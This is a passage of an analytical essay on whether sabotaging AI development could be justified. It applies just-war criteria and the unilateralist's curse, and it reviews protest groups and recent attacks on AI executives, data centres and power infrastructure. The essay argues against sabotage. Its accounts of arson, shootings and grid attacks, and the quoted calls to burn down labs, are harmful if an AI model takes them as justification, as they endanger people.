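Deterring investment could also be harder. Investors in AI hope for enormous profits, so *P* is large and saboteurs would have to cause very large losses to outweigh it. A new pipeline needs decades of safe operation to repay its owners, while AI companies replace their models often and may care more about the next one than the last. They might respond to sabotage by spending more on security and becoming more secretive, which would make it harder for outsiders to check what they are building. A government that considered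 AI vital to national power might protect the companies and help them rebuild.

Malm's rules for choosing targets don't transfer easily to AI either. He can distinguish a superyacht from a peasant's stove, but the same AI model may write advertisements for one customer and help another find a medical diagnosis. Smith's condition about broken agreements is also harder to meet, since no treaty like the Paris Agreement commits governments to limit AI's capabilities.

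Finally, Malm expects the public to become more tolerant of sabotage as the planet warms, because each fire and flood will remind people of the cause. Small AI accidents might have a similar effect if they come before larger ones. But some people fear an AI catastrophe that arrives with little warning. Saboteurs would then have to act while most people still thought them mistaken, and if they succeeded, nobody would see the disaster they had prevented.

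In his exchange with Sherrell, *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?*, Malm says that fossil fuels are like projectiles fired into humanity, mostly at poorer countries, and that destroying them is therefore self-defence. Carbon dioxide is already causing harm, but people still disagree about whether AI development has set comparable harm in motion.

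## Sabotage as defence of other people

Malm mentions self-defence only briefly, but Dylan Manson of the University of California, Los Angeles, has built a theory of sabotage around it. His paper *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (2024) starts from the common belief that people may destroy an attacker's weapon to protect themselves or someone else. It is usually wrong to smash other people's property, but hardly anyone would blame a bystander who smashed a gunman's rifle before he could fire. Manson argues that some ecotage is permissible for the same reason. In his view, someone who disables a pipeline may literally be defending the people whom the oil would harm.

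If he is right, much of the argument about civil disobedience no longer matters. The bystander does not need to address the public or wait for the police, and can admit that smashing a rifle is violent. Manson accepts that ecotage is often both secret and violent towards things. But he assumes that it is wrong unless there is a strong reason for it, because it breaks the law and usually destroys property.

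He borrows his conditions from just war theory, the long tradition of argument about when a state may go to war and how it may fight:

- Just cause: someone is wrongly threatening something as important as a person's life.
- Reasonable chance of success: the act has a real prospect of protecting what is under threat.
- Proportionality: the act does not do more harm than the threat warrants.
- Necessity: nothing less harmful would work.
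- Discrimination: the act targets property and never people.

Saboteurs also need a justification they could offer to the public, one that appeals to society's own moral standards and not just to private moral conviction.

### The Dakota Access sabotage

Manson's main example is Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, the two Catholic Workers whom Malm admires. Reznicek and Montoya believed that the Dakota Access pipeline, which carries crude oil 1,172 miles from North Dakota to Illinois, would leak and contaminate drinking water. Grist, an American environmental magazine, reports that they spent the summer of 2016 trying to stop it without sabotage. They attended hearings, gathered signatures, marched, went on hunger strike and locked themselves to digging machines. By late autumn the pipe crossed all of Iowa.

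On the night of the presidential election that November, they burned machinery at a construction site, causing damage that Grist puts at $2.5 million. Over the next six months they set more fires and damaged the pipeline in several places. They stopped in May 2017, when they found that oil was already flowing, and in July they read a confession in front of the state regulator that had issued the permits.

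The usual estimates of what they achieved come from Stop Fossil Fuels, an anonymous collective that studies ways to halt the burning of fossil fuels. It put the damage at about $6 million and the delay at about two months, or 30 million barrels of oil. The National Catholic Reporter gave a more cautious estimate of several million dollars and a delay of weeks. Manson uses the collective's figures as an illustration without vouching for them. Even by those figures, the damage was only about 0.16 per cent of the pipeline's $3.78 billion budget, and insurers probably paid for it.

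Both women pleaded guilty to conspiring to damage an energy facility. A federal judge sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison and ordered her to pay $3,198,512.70 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Des Moines Woman Sentenced to Eight Years in Prison* (2021). The same judge later sentenced Montoya to six years, as WDBO's *Climate activist who targeted Dakota Access Pipeline sentenced to 6 years* (2022) reports. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld Reznicek's sentence in *United States v. Jessica Reznicek* (2022). The sentencing judge had said she would have imposed the same sentence without the terrorism adjustment.

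Manson thinks they had a just cause if the oil endangered lives. Their chance of success depends on what they were defending people against. Nobody can stop climate change by damaging one pipeline, and Manson agrees that futile defence doesn't count as defence. If they were defending people against this pipeline's own emissions, they had some success for two months, though somebody would still have to show that those emissions harm people or exceed a fair share. Manson also suggests that an act can have a reasonable chance of success as a necessary part of a promising long-term strategy, even if it achieves little alone.

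That last suggestion is reasonable, but saboteurs can easily abuse it, because nearly any act can be part of some strategy. The strategy has to exist, be promising and require the sabotage. Delaying 30 million barrels is also less impressive than it sounds, because oil that doesn't flow in March can flow in May. The delay saved lives only if some of that oil stayed in the ground for good.

Manson says defence must be proportionate, so one may not break somebody's leg to stop a pinch. He weighs the $6 million against the harm the oil would do, but he also counts the less direct harms of sabotage, which can turn the public against a movement, encourage people with worse motives and give governments an excuse to restrict civil liberties. He is still wary of giving public opinion too much weight, because campaigners who always avoided a backlash would never challenge anything popular.

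Manson's view of symbolic protest is almost the reverse of the Plowshares view. In 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, threw tomato soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. He thinks this was a mistake, because it predictably angered people and defended nothing. Damage that only conveys a message does not count as defence, even though a clear message makes damage easier to accept as civil disobedience.

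Manson thinks Reznicek and Montoya could plausibly say they had acted as a last resort. But he prefers the Valve Turners, five activists who in 2016 shut off four pipelines carrying Canadian oil into the United States. They warned the operators first and damaged almost nothing. The operators could also undo the shutdown fairly easily, which makes it easier to justify morally but less effective.

Reznicek and Montoya hurt nobody and said they had never threatened human life. But the judge found that Reznicek's vandalism had created "a grave risk to others", and Manson concedes that fires may endanger the emergency crews who respond to them. Grist reports that when the women found oil in the pipe, they realised they might have blown themselves up. They meant to meet the condition of discrimination, but it seems they did so partly by luck. Manson thinks one can make a case for what they did,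 but not a straightforward one.

### The democratic objection

In a democracy, people who lose an argument about a pipeline are supposed to accept the result and keep arguing. Saboteurs seem instead to force their own moral view on everybody else. Manson takes this objection seriously, which is why he requires a public justification.

Manson replies that there are values nobody may reject. If a majority voted to let a company kill people, the killing would still be unacceptable, and someone who damaged the company's equipment to prevent it would not be imposing an eccentric opinion. He therefore thinks the objection is weakest against sabotage that protects basic human rights. It is stronger against sabotage in defence of an animal's right to life, because people disagree about whether animals have one. Sabotage to prevent needless animal suffering falls somewhere in between, since many laws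 already forbid cruelty.

Sometimes saboteurs can claim to be upholding a collective decision. The International Whaling Commission declared the ocean around Antarctica a whale sanctuary in 1994, and Japanese ships kept hunting there. Manson thinks that Sea Shepherd, a group that damages whaling ships, plausibly meets the necessity condition because governments had failed to enforce their own rules.

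His reply deals with disagreement about values, but people also disagree about facts. Suppose a man is pouring a chemical into a town's reservoir. Everybody in the town agrees that their lives matter, but they disagree about whether the chemical is poisonous, and the water board has tested and approved it. A resident who wrecks the man's lorry acts on a value the whole town shares, but she replaces the board's judgement about the chemical with her own. She may be right, but the town set up the board to make that judgement.

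This is a bigger problem for opponents of AI than for Manson's saboteurs. Both can appeal to the value of human life, but people agree much less about the facts of AI.

### Two doubts about calling it defence

Steve Vanderheiden, a political theorist, also draws on just war theory to argue that ecotage can sometimes be justified. But in *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance* (2005), he rejects what he calls "the rhetoric of defensive warfare". He was responding to Dave Foreman, a founder of the radical group Earth First!, who described ecotage as a kind of self-defence. Vanderheiden thought this language might stir up people who already agreed with Foreman, but would drive away potential allies and make saboteurs more likely to ignore the moral limits on their actions.

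People have used the language of defence in this way. Manson himself cites a scholar who argued that most American citizens are legitimate targets because they eat meat and support research on animals. He also cites a group that has killed at least 37 people, supposedly in defence of wilderness. He answers that just war theory supplies the limits that such people ignore. He seems right about the theory, but Vanderheiden worries about what happens when angry people use the word "defence", and they may well remember the word and forget the five conditions.

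Vanderheiden's conditions are narrower than Manson's in one important respect. He suggests that sabotage should be directed at activity that is both unjust and illegal, when the authorities have failed to enforce the law, serious and irreversible damage is imminent, and both legal means and appeals to the public have failed or are bound to fail. One of his examples is a company that illegally cuts down old trees on protected public land while officials look away. He rejects setting fire to a dealership that sells heavy, fuel-hungry vehicles, because selling them is legal and the harm is neither unique nor imminent.

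Vanderheiden also thinks it would be wrong to attack laboratories that develop genetically modified crops, because a technology still in development does not yet pose an imminent threat. On his account, sabotaging the training of an advanced AI model would be unjustified both because training is generally legal and because the most serious danger comes from models that nobody has finished.

In 1990 the philosopher Michael Martin (not the Brian Martin who wrote about sabotage and nonviolent campaigns) raised a more practical doubt. Manson quotes him as saying that ecotage could be right in principle because of its consequences, but that its advocates had never fully shown this in an actual case. His main reason was that ordinary civil disobedience also costs companies and governments a lot of money and attracts publicity. If it can achieve as much as ecotage, saboteurs need some further reason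 to destroy property.

Manson's figures are a partial answer. Stop Fossil Fuels calculated that two women delayed the pipeline for about as long as the thousands of people in the wider campaign against it did. But the collective was not neutral, and its calculation left out the women's combined prison sentences of 14 years. Martin could reasonably say that nobody had yet given him the example he asked for.

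### Whether AI development gives just cause

Some of the people who build advanced AI say it might kill everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If that is even roughly right, AI companies are exposing billions of people to a risk those people never agreed to. Manson accepts that a raised risk of killing people can give just cause, though the case is weaker than when the link to a death is direct.

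The same newsletter reports that Hubinger considered current models low-risk. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Its best guess about the company's models as of July was similar, mainly because their abilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Other researchers think that extinction is very unlikely and that figures such as 10 per cent are guesses, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate them.

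Someone who deletes a current model to delay its successors is probably destroying something that couldn't cause the catastrophe they fear. This seems more like burning down an inventor's workshop because later designs might be deadly than like smashing a gunman's rifle.

The saboteur could answer that it may be impossible to stop a dangerous model once it exists, so waiting until the threat is imminent would be waiting too long. This is a good point about defence in general. People normally have to wait because something gentler might still work until the last moment, so if the last chance to act comes early, they may act early. But AI developers start many training runs, and nobody can tell which of them offers the last chance. People could have made the same argument for sabotaging the training of earlier models, which did not end the world.

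Multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake does not solve the problem. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and one training run contributes a thousandth of it. The run then adds a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, which with eight billion people alive means 800,000 expected deaths. Almost any act looks proportionate next to that figure, including acts that Manson absolutely rules out. A bystander also needs good reason to believe that the person in front of them is an attacker, and a one in 10,000 chance does not provide it. Societies do restrict people who impose small risks of terrible harm, but through rules that everyone can contest.

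Sabotage could also cause harms that this sum leaves out. Hospitals and other customers may depend on the model. AI safety researchers often need access to the most advanced models, so destroying one could set back their work. A government that didn't know who was responsible might blame a rival country.

Discrimination seems easier to satisfy, since a file has no people inside it who could be hurt. But Manson's defence of the line between property and people relies on how pipelines work. He argues that harming a person would almost never be necessary, because people nearly always cause the harm through a machine, and stopping the machine is enough. With AI, stopping the machine may not be enough, for the reason behind Gandhi's remark about men and bridges.

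Advocates of sabotage as defence should not conclude that attacking engineers is permissible. Manson's second argument against harming people, that killing would be wildly disproportionate, doesn't depend on claims about machines. He also says that if the distinction between property and people ever failed, ecotage should be forbidden without exception, because permitting it would also permit murder. If the defence argument seems to justify attacking an object's makers as well as the object, that is a reason to distrust the argument in this case.

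### Refusing, resigning and speaking out

Reznicek and Montoya did not work for the pipeline company, so they could not protest by resigning. Many of the people best placed to damage an AI model work for the company training it. They can instead refuse to work on a project, resign, or tell the public and legislators what worries them.

Several employees of AI companies resigned in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called the company's culture "broken". On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers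 of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which called on safety-minded staff to resign too.

A company can replace an employee who resigns, perhaps with someone less worried, and a person who stays may be able to insist on a safety test that their replacement would skip. So resigning might not be enough, but this doesn't show that sabotage would do better. The saboteur usually loses the job too, along with any chance that colleagues and legislators will listen. Coxon could explain himself in public the day he left, whereas people who secretly spoil a training run have to stay quiet for the sabotage to work.

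In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he feared that Germany was building one, and he later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to make the atomic bomb. He left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Leaving at least let him put his own part right, but an engineer who deleted the only copy of something because of a similar mistake could not restore it.

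The condition of necessity is easiest to meet in an emergency. Manson says that someone who is in the right place may have no time to contact the authorities before irreversible damage occurs. If an engineer saw an AI system attacking a hospital's computers and could stop it only by damaging it, few people would object, and the company itself would presumably want it stopped. Deciding alone that a training run with months left should never finish is very different, because there is plenty of time to try something else first.

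### How much time sabotage would gain

Sabotaging the leading developer gains no more time than its lead over its nearest rival, because the rival can then overtake it. If the leader loses three months and the rival is one month behind, the world gains at most one month.

To gain the full three months, saboteurs would have to set back the leader and every developer less than three months behind it. Suppose four developers would otherwise finish now, in one month, in two months and in five months. Delaying only the leader by three months gains one month, delaying the first two gains two, and delaying the first three gains three. If saboteurs attacked the first three companies and each attempt had an even chance of working, independently of the others, the average gain would be a little under one month.

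Even these figures are too favourable to the saboteur, because they treat the setback as lasting. A developer that loses a model may get back to the same point faster the second time. And if the leader's system had a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the rival's had an 8 per cent chance, the saboteur would have gained a month but put the more dangerous project in the lead.

There are two decent replies. Even a month's delay could matter, for instance if a government was about to bring a safety rule into force. Sabotage could also serve a long-term strategy, as Manson suggests, by alerting the public or making every developer more hesitant. Both replies depend on other people using the time or attention well.

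They also depend on sabotage not making the rest of the strategy harder. Any plan that stopped the race would need rival companies, and probably rival countries, to trust each other enough to slow down together. A developer that had just lost a model to an unknown saboteur would be likely to suspect its competitors. Sabotage might therefore damage the trust needed to extend a month's delay.

### The unilateralist's curse

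Someone could accept Manson's theory and still misjudge the facts. The more people who can act on their own judgement, the more likely one of them is to get it wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They adapted the idea from auctions, where each bidder guesses what an item is worth and the highest guess wins, so the winner has probably paid too much.

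One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. He thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one person who underestimated the harm was enough to create a national pest.

The arithmetic is simple. If *N* people each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging that a harmful act is right, and each acts on their own judgement, the chance that at least one of them acts is

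*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten people each have a 5 per cent chance of error, *P*, the chance that at least one of them errs, is about 40 per cent. With fifty people it is about 92 per cent. None of them needs to be selfish, reckless or biased. Bostrom and his colleagues assume that the people involved all want the best for everyone and are too cautious as often as they are too bold. In one of their cases, a moderately harmful act has about a 50 per cent chance of happening when only four people could carry it out.

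Sometimes one person can spoil something that others are doing. If a project is actually good, and any of fifty employees could ruin it, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it survives. The problem is worse when the act can't be undone, such as destroying the only copy of a model.

The 92 per cent figure depends on the fifty people making their mistakes independently. People who fear AI often read the same essays, trust the same forecasters and talk to each other, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. If the fifty fell into five groups whose members always thought alike, the chance that somebody acted wrongly would drop to about 23 per cent. If all fifty thought alike, it would drop to 5 per cent, but if one was wrong, all would be. The average number of people who reach the wrong conclusion is two and a half however their opinions are linked.

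Agreement is also less reassuring when people get their opinions from the same source. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical population in which most people follow one guru, so any act the guru approves of has majority support. That support is little evidence that the guru is right. Similarly, a would-be saboteur's friends may all agree with them only because they all read the same things.

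The figure of 5 per cent is also an assumption. Many people who wrongly concluded that sabotage was right would be too afraid of prison to do it. If only one in ten went ahead, the chance for fifty people would fall to about 22 per cent. But large AI companies have thousands of employees, and the same calculation for a thousand people gives more than 99 per cent.

Another objection is that sensible people would notice the problem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, also on LessWrong, points out that the curse applies to people who act on their first impression. Suppose five people each have an impression that is right three times out of four, and only one of them favours acting. If she knew that the other four disagreed, she should put the chance that she was right at less than 4 per cent. Even if she doesn't know, she can reason that her choice matters only if nobody else acts,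 and ask why nobody else would.

This is good advice, but it works less well for sabotage than for publishing a paper, the example in the post. Colleagues who don't sabotage a project may think sabotage is wrong, or they may not want to go to prison. A saboteur can always explain away their colleagues' inaction as fear.

The post also shows that voting works much better than private reasoning. If fifteen people with impressions of that quality vote, the majority is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. But people planning a crime can't easily poll everyone who might have a useful opinion. Vanderheiden suggested that saboteurs should deliberate carefully, in place of the democratic process they were bypassing, but doubted that secret groups could do it well. Montoya's case gives some support to his doubt. She later tried to withdraw her guilty plea, and Unicorn Riot's *Ruby Montoya Seeks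 to Withdraw Guilty Plea* quotes her lawyers' claim that activists had coerced her without giving her the information she needed to judge their requests. In 2017 Reznicek had said that the two of them acted entirely alone.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone as the number of people who could act grows. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), sums up one form of the principle as "comply in action, defy in thought". They suggest deferring to existing laws and customs wherever doing so would remove the problem. Laws against criminal damage remove it in the case of sabotage, because a person who obeys them doesn't act on a private estimate of the danger.

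The obvious objection is that AI companies are unilateralists too. If most informed people thought a system was too dangerous to build, and one company built it because its estimate was the most optimistic, that company would be repeating Austin's mistake with the rabbits. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, supports the comparison in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016). He argues that institutions such as drug trials and international negotiations already protect society from many overconfident individuals. He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, and names future AI as a case that combines a new technology, weak regulation and a small chance of disaster.

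The saboteur is right that the law restrains one side much more than the other. Developers can usually go ahead on their own estimate of the risk, while anyone who stops them by force commits a crime. This imbalance is a strong argument for laws that take the decision away from individual companies. But it doesn't make the saboteur's estimate more reliable, because the most worried person in a large group is as likely to be badly mistaken as the most hopeful one.

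## Where AI protest groups draw the line, and what has been attacked

The main groups protesting against advanced AI reject the argument from defence of others, even though many campaigners believe that AI could kill everyone and so should find the argument especially tempting. The groups disagree about whether protesters should ever break the law, and neither of the two best-known groups has published much about property damage.

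### PauseAI and Stop AI

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in 2023 to campaign for a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. The group mostly holds small protests outside AI companies' offices. Protesters agree to follow its *Protesters Code of Conduct*, which rules out physical and verbal aggression and makes them responsible for obeying the law. PauseAI's separate *Code of Conduct*, which covers its events and online forums, bans threats, intimidation and sharing people's private information. Neither code mentions property damage.

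PauseAI hardly needs to mention property damage, because its rule about obeying the law already forbids nearly all of it, whether or not it counts as violence. The rule is stricter than the Fort Benning promise, which allowed trespass, and taken literally it would also have ruled out the lunch-counter sit-ins.

PauseAI's protest code describes violence as the quickest way to undermine the group's message, which is a tactical objection. After the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, the group added a moral one. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls such attacks "morally wrong" and says the group avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whatever they might achieve.

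Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, says she "kicked them out" (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban AI that is smarter than humans. In its published proposal, it says it will do everything possible "short of violence" and promises to condemn anyone who turns violent. It blocks roads and company entrances, and says criminal records won't matter if everybody is dead. It hopes to draw 3.5 per cent of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from Erica Chenoweth's research. That research is about overthrowing governments, so it is a weak guide here, as it was with Malm's pipelines. The group admits that peaceful civil disobedience may not work.

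Like the Plowshares activists, Stop AI treated the trial as part of the protest. The 2024 post *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains that members planned to plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. They hoped winning would let them keep blocking OpenAI's entrances lawfully.

The proposal doesn't specify whether violence includes damaging property. Stop AI does count it as violence, according to a campaigner against AI risk who wrote about the group on LessWrong in April 2026. Yet the group also wants governments to destroy AI models, starting with every model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly its figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its objection to private sabotage is therefore about who destroys the models.

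### Three reasons to count property damage as violence

The same campaigner explained why opponents of AI should define violence broadly. The essay concedes that attacks on people are importantly different from attacks on things, and that if "violence" covers both, English has no separate word left for the attacks on people. It still prefers the broad definition for three reasons:

- Many other people use it, and a movement that looks violent can't repair the damage by arguing about words.
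- Attacks on property can escalate, because the law commonly lets owners use proportionate force against people to defend what they own.
- Attacks on property can hurt people, and it is hard to set fire to a building without some risk of this.

The campaigner makes an exception for graffiti. Violence has to involve force, and most people wouldn't call a painted slogan violent.

George Lakey gave much the same reason about public perception, and Tom Hastings shared the worry about fire. The point about escalation adds a danger that comes from the owner's lawful response rather than from saboteurs growing bolder, but it applies only when somebody is there to respond.

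All three are reasons for a movement to avoid damage, but they don't show that damage is violence. The graffiti exception also allows more than the campaigner probably intended, because deleting a company's best model involves no force either. PauseAI's rule about obeying the law would prohibit that deletion.

### The break with Sam Kirchner

In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about human extinction and more about AI's other harms. Kirchner thought the group was abandoning its message. According to Morgan (2026), he walked out of a planning meeting in November, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me."

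Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him. He then disappeared and missed a court date. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that, by Stop AI's account, the member he assaulted had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group warned the police and the AI companies. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and the company told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place. Members of Stop AI told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and nobody is known to have been harmed at OpenAI.

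Kirchner's friends described a man under great strain, consumed by the fear that AI would harm his sister. It would be unfair to treat him mainly as an example of an argument. Still, Stop AI's defense of nonviolence may be weak. If a criminal record doesn't matter because everybody may die, a frightened person can argue that no other restraint matters either, including the promise not to hurt people. A group that also thinks violence is wrong in itself, as PauseAI does, still has a reason to stay nonviolent when its tactics seem to be failing.

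The group kept its promise to condemn violence, even though the man was its cofounder. In a statement included in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said it was deeply committed to nonviolence and to protecting human life. At its last public event of the year, a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, members prayed for everyone's protection, including that of people who work at AI companies.

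### Force by states and force by individuals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned for many years that AI could exterminate humanity, argues that a government may be justified in destroying a data centre when a protester is not. In 2023 he wrote in *TIME* that governments enforcing an international ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Critics have since quoted him as calling for people to bomb data centres, and he answers them in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026).

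Yudkowsky thinks lawful force differs from banditry because people can predict it and avoid it. A citizen who pays her taxes knows that the government won't shoot her over them. Lawful force comes from a short list of sources, and even a fairly dim person can learn their rules. He doesn't claim that this makes the rules just.

He wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for the largest AI systems into a limited number of data centres, under international supervision. If North Korea stole chips and built a data centre outside the system, the other countries should warn it plainly, and destroy the building with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. (A commenter reminded him that he had once imagined, in an interview, a treaty enforced with nuclear weapons. He had since withdrawn the example and apologised for it.)

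He argues that private violence can't achieve the same thing. A ban has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built next door. Ruining one company wouldn't help much, because Nvidia, the main chip supplier, can't meet demand, and the company's rivals would buy its share. Attacks also harm the campaign for a treaty, which he thinks is the only thing that could work. He suspects that this is why some AI enthusiasts taunt AI's opponents for not being violent.

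A commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but doubted that it always comes from the state. The commenter argued that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, its claim to use force rested on its loyalty to rules the king was breaking. Governments can also use force capriciously. The objection seems right but incomplete. Predictability can't be enough by itself, because a gangster running a protection racket may be very predictable. Law has a better claim than the gangster partly because the people who live under it have some say in it, or ought to.

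The North Korean case is awkward because North Korea would be punished under a treaty it had never signed. Yudkowsky answers that a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet is everybody's business. That is a fair reply if he is right about the danger, and the countries that signed would at least have had to convince each other, whereas a saboteur doesn't have to convince anyone.

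His distinction has little to do with people versus property. A missile strike on a data centre might kill its staff, so the strike he would allow is more violent on any definition than the smashed window he condemns. Some readers were uneasy that he spent most of the essay arguing that private violence would fail, which could suggest that he would approve if it worked. According to one of them, he has denied this and pointed to his older view that people shouldn't trust themselves to let ends justify means.

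### People who have defended sabotage

Hardly anyone has made a sustained public case for privately sabotaging AI development. John Sherman, an American podcast host, came close when he said that the "proper reaction" to the risks of AI was to burn down the labs, though Transformer's report of the remark includes no supporting argument. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him in 2025 to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him when the remark became known. He later started an organisation that tells the public about extinction risk.

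Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* describes statements in which Kirchner treated almost anything he did as justifiable, on the grounds that OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth." This version of the argument from defence claims just cause but omits Manson's other four conditions.

Anarchist groups in Europe have defended their own attacks mostly by citing harms they think AI is already doing. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes two examples. The Vulkangruppe, a German network, presented an attack on Berlin's power supply as resistance to the fossil fuel industry and to AI's demand for electricity, meant to protect the Earth and everyone living on it. People who attacked a data centre site in France accused its operator, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, claiming that it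 worked with companies developing AI for border control and for weapons used in Gaza.

Rawls's doubts about protests based on forecasts don't apply in the same way to these claims, which concern present wrongs. But the claims still depend on facts, such as what work Equinix does and for whom. The Seeds of Hope women had to defend their claims about the Hawk jets before a jury, whereas people who publish an anonymous statement never have to answer questions about it.

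More careful arguments appear in the comments on essays that oppose violence. The post *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that attacks on AI developers would lead governments to treat AI as a security matter and make decisions about it in secret. Companies would cancel outside audits, and employees who raised concerns would come under suspicion. The Chinese government would refuse to deal with any movement linked to private violence, which could end the hope of a treaty.

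One commenter condemned violence but thought the post had missed the obvious alternative, that saboteurs might attack equipment and leave researchers alone. The commenter argued that small groups have often caused trouble for powerful states, and that a separate radical faction need not discredit the mainstream, just as radical environmentalists had not discredited ordinary climate campaigners.

The post does address equipment in one respect, noting that hospitals and emergency services share cloud providers with AI companies, so an attack on the machines could kill people who have nothing to do with AI. The aftermath of the Altman attack isn't encouraging for the idea of a separate faction. The suspect belonged to neither PauseAI nor Stop AI, yet within days both had to answer reporters' questions about him.

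A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared violence to a hunger strike, saying both show the public that somebody is serious. But hunger strikers take the suffering on themselves, as Gandhians recommend, and an attack is a much less clear signal. Another commenter noted that people might take an attack as proof of conviction or as proof that the attacker, and the movement, had gone mad.

The lack of a developed case for sabotage is only weak evidence that no good one exists. A reader of *Rejecting Violence* remarked that people who support terrorism are unlikely to correct the piece's mistakes. Its author replied that they had asked two AI systems for criticism but left out the best opposing arguments for fear of being quoted out of context.

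### Attacks on people

Nobody knows how many attacks on AI there have been. Lubrano, who studies hostility to technology at the University of Bath, points out that no comprehensive database exists, and that existing ones file these attacks under headings like "anarchist". The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) found that online threats to sabotage AI data centres had multiplied over the previous year, but most threats are not carried out. The cases below are prominent ones, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

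Early on 10 April 2026, someone tried to set fire to Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters a few hours later. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, summarises the allegations against him. According to the federal complaint, he told security staff that he meant to burn the building and kill anyone inside. He reportedly carried a list of the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. No court had established any of this when the article appeared.

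PauseAI said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public server over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. One read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After he was told firmly that it would, he stopped posting.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers without anyone calling for violence. Lubrano thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. Yudkowsky, responding to the same charge, said society can't restrict what everyone else may discuss because of how an unstable person might react. Weiss-Blatt may well be right that frightening claims sometimes have this effect, which gives campaigners a reason to make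 them carefully but has no bearing on whether they are true. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought nonviolent groups were all the more important because they gave people "something other than violence to do."

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. Gibson woke after midnight and found a note under his doormat that read "No Data Centers". The allegations in this case were also unproven when *Beyond Misuse* was published. The note doesn't mention AI, and many people oppose data centres because of noise, water or electricity bills.

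Both attacks hit buildings, but they count as violence against people on Marcou's definition and nearly everyone else's, because anyone who attacks a home at night is at least reckless about the people asleep inside. *Beyond Misuse* suggests why a councillor might become a target. When someone loses a job or a benefit payment because of an automated system, it is often hard to say who made the decision, and people may turn their anger on whoever is visible.

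### Attacks on property

According to Lubrano, an anarchist cell set fire in November 2025 to a site that Equinix was building for AI training in Meudon, outside Paris. In January 2026 the Vulkangruppe attacked power cables in Berlin, cutting off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. Lubrano, writing in May, mentions no arrests for either attack.

The Berlin attack is the clearest case of property damage that mostly hurt bystanders. The attackers said they were protecting the people who live on the Earth, but they cut power in midwinter to households that had no more to do with AI than anyone else. An attack on a technology park near the city had already cut off tens of thousands of homes in 2025, so anyone planning another had reason to know it could do the same. The Berlin attack is hard to reconcile with Malm's limits or Marcou's safeguarding test.

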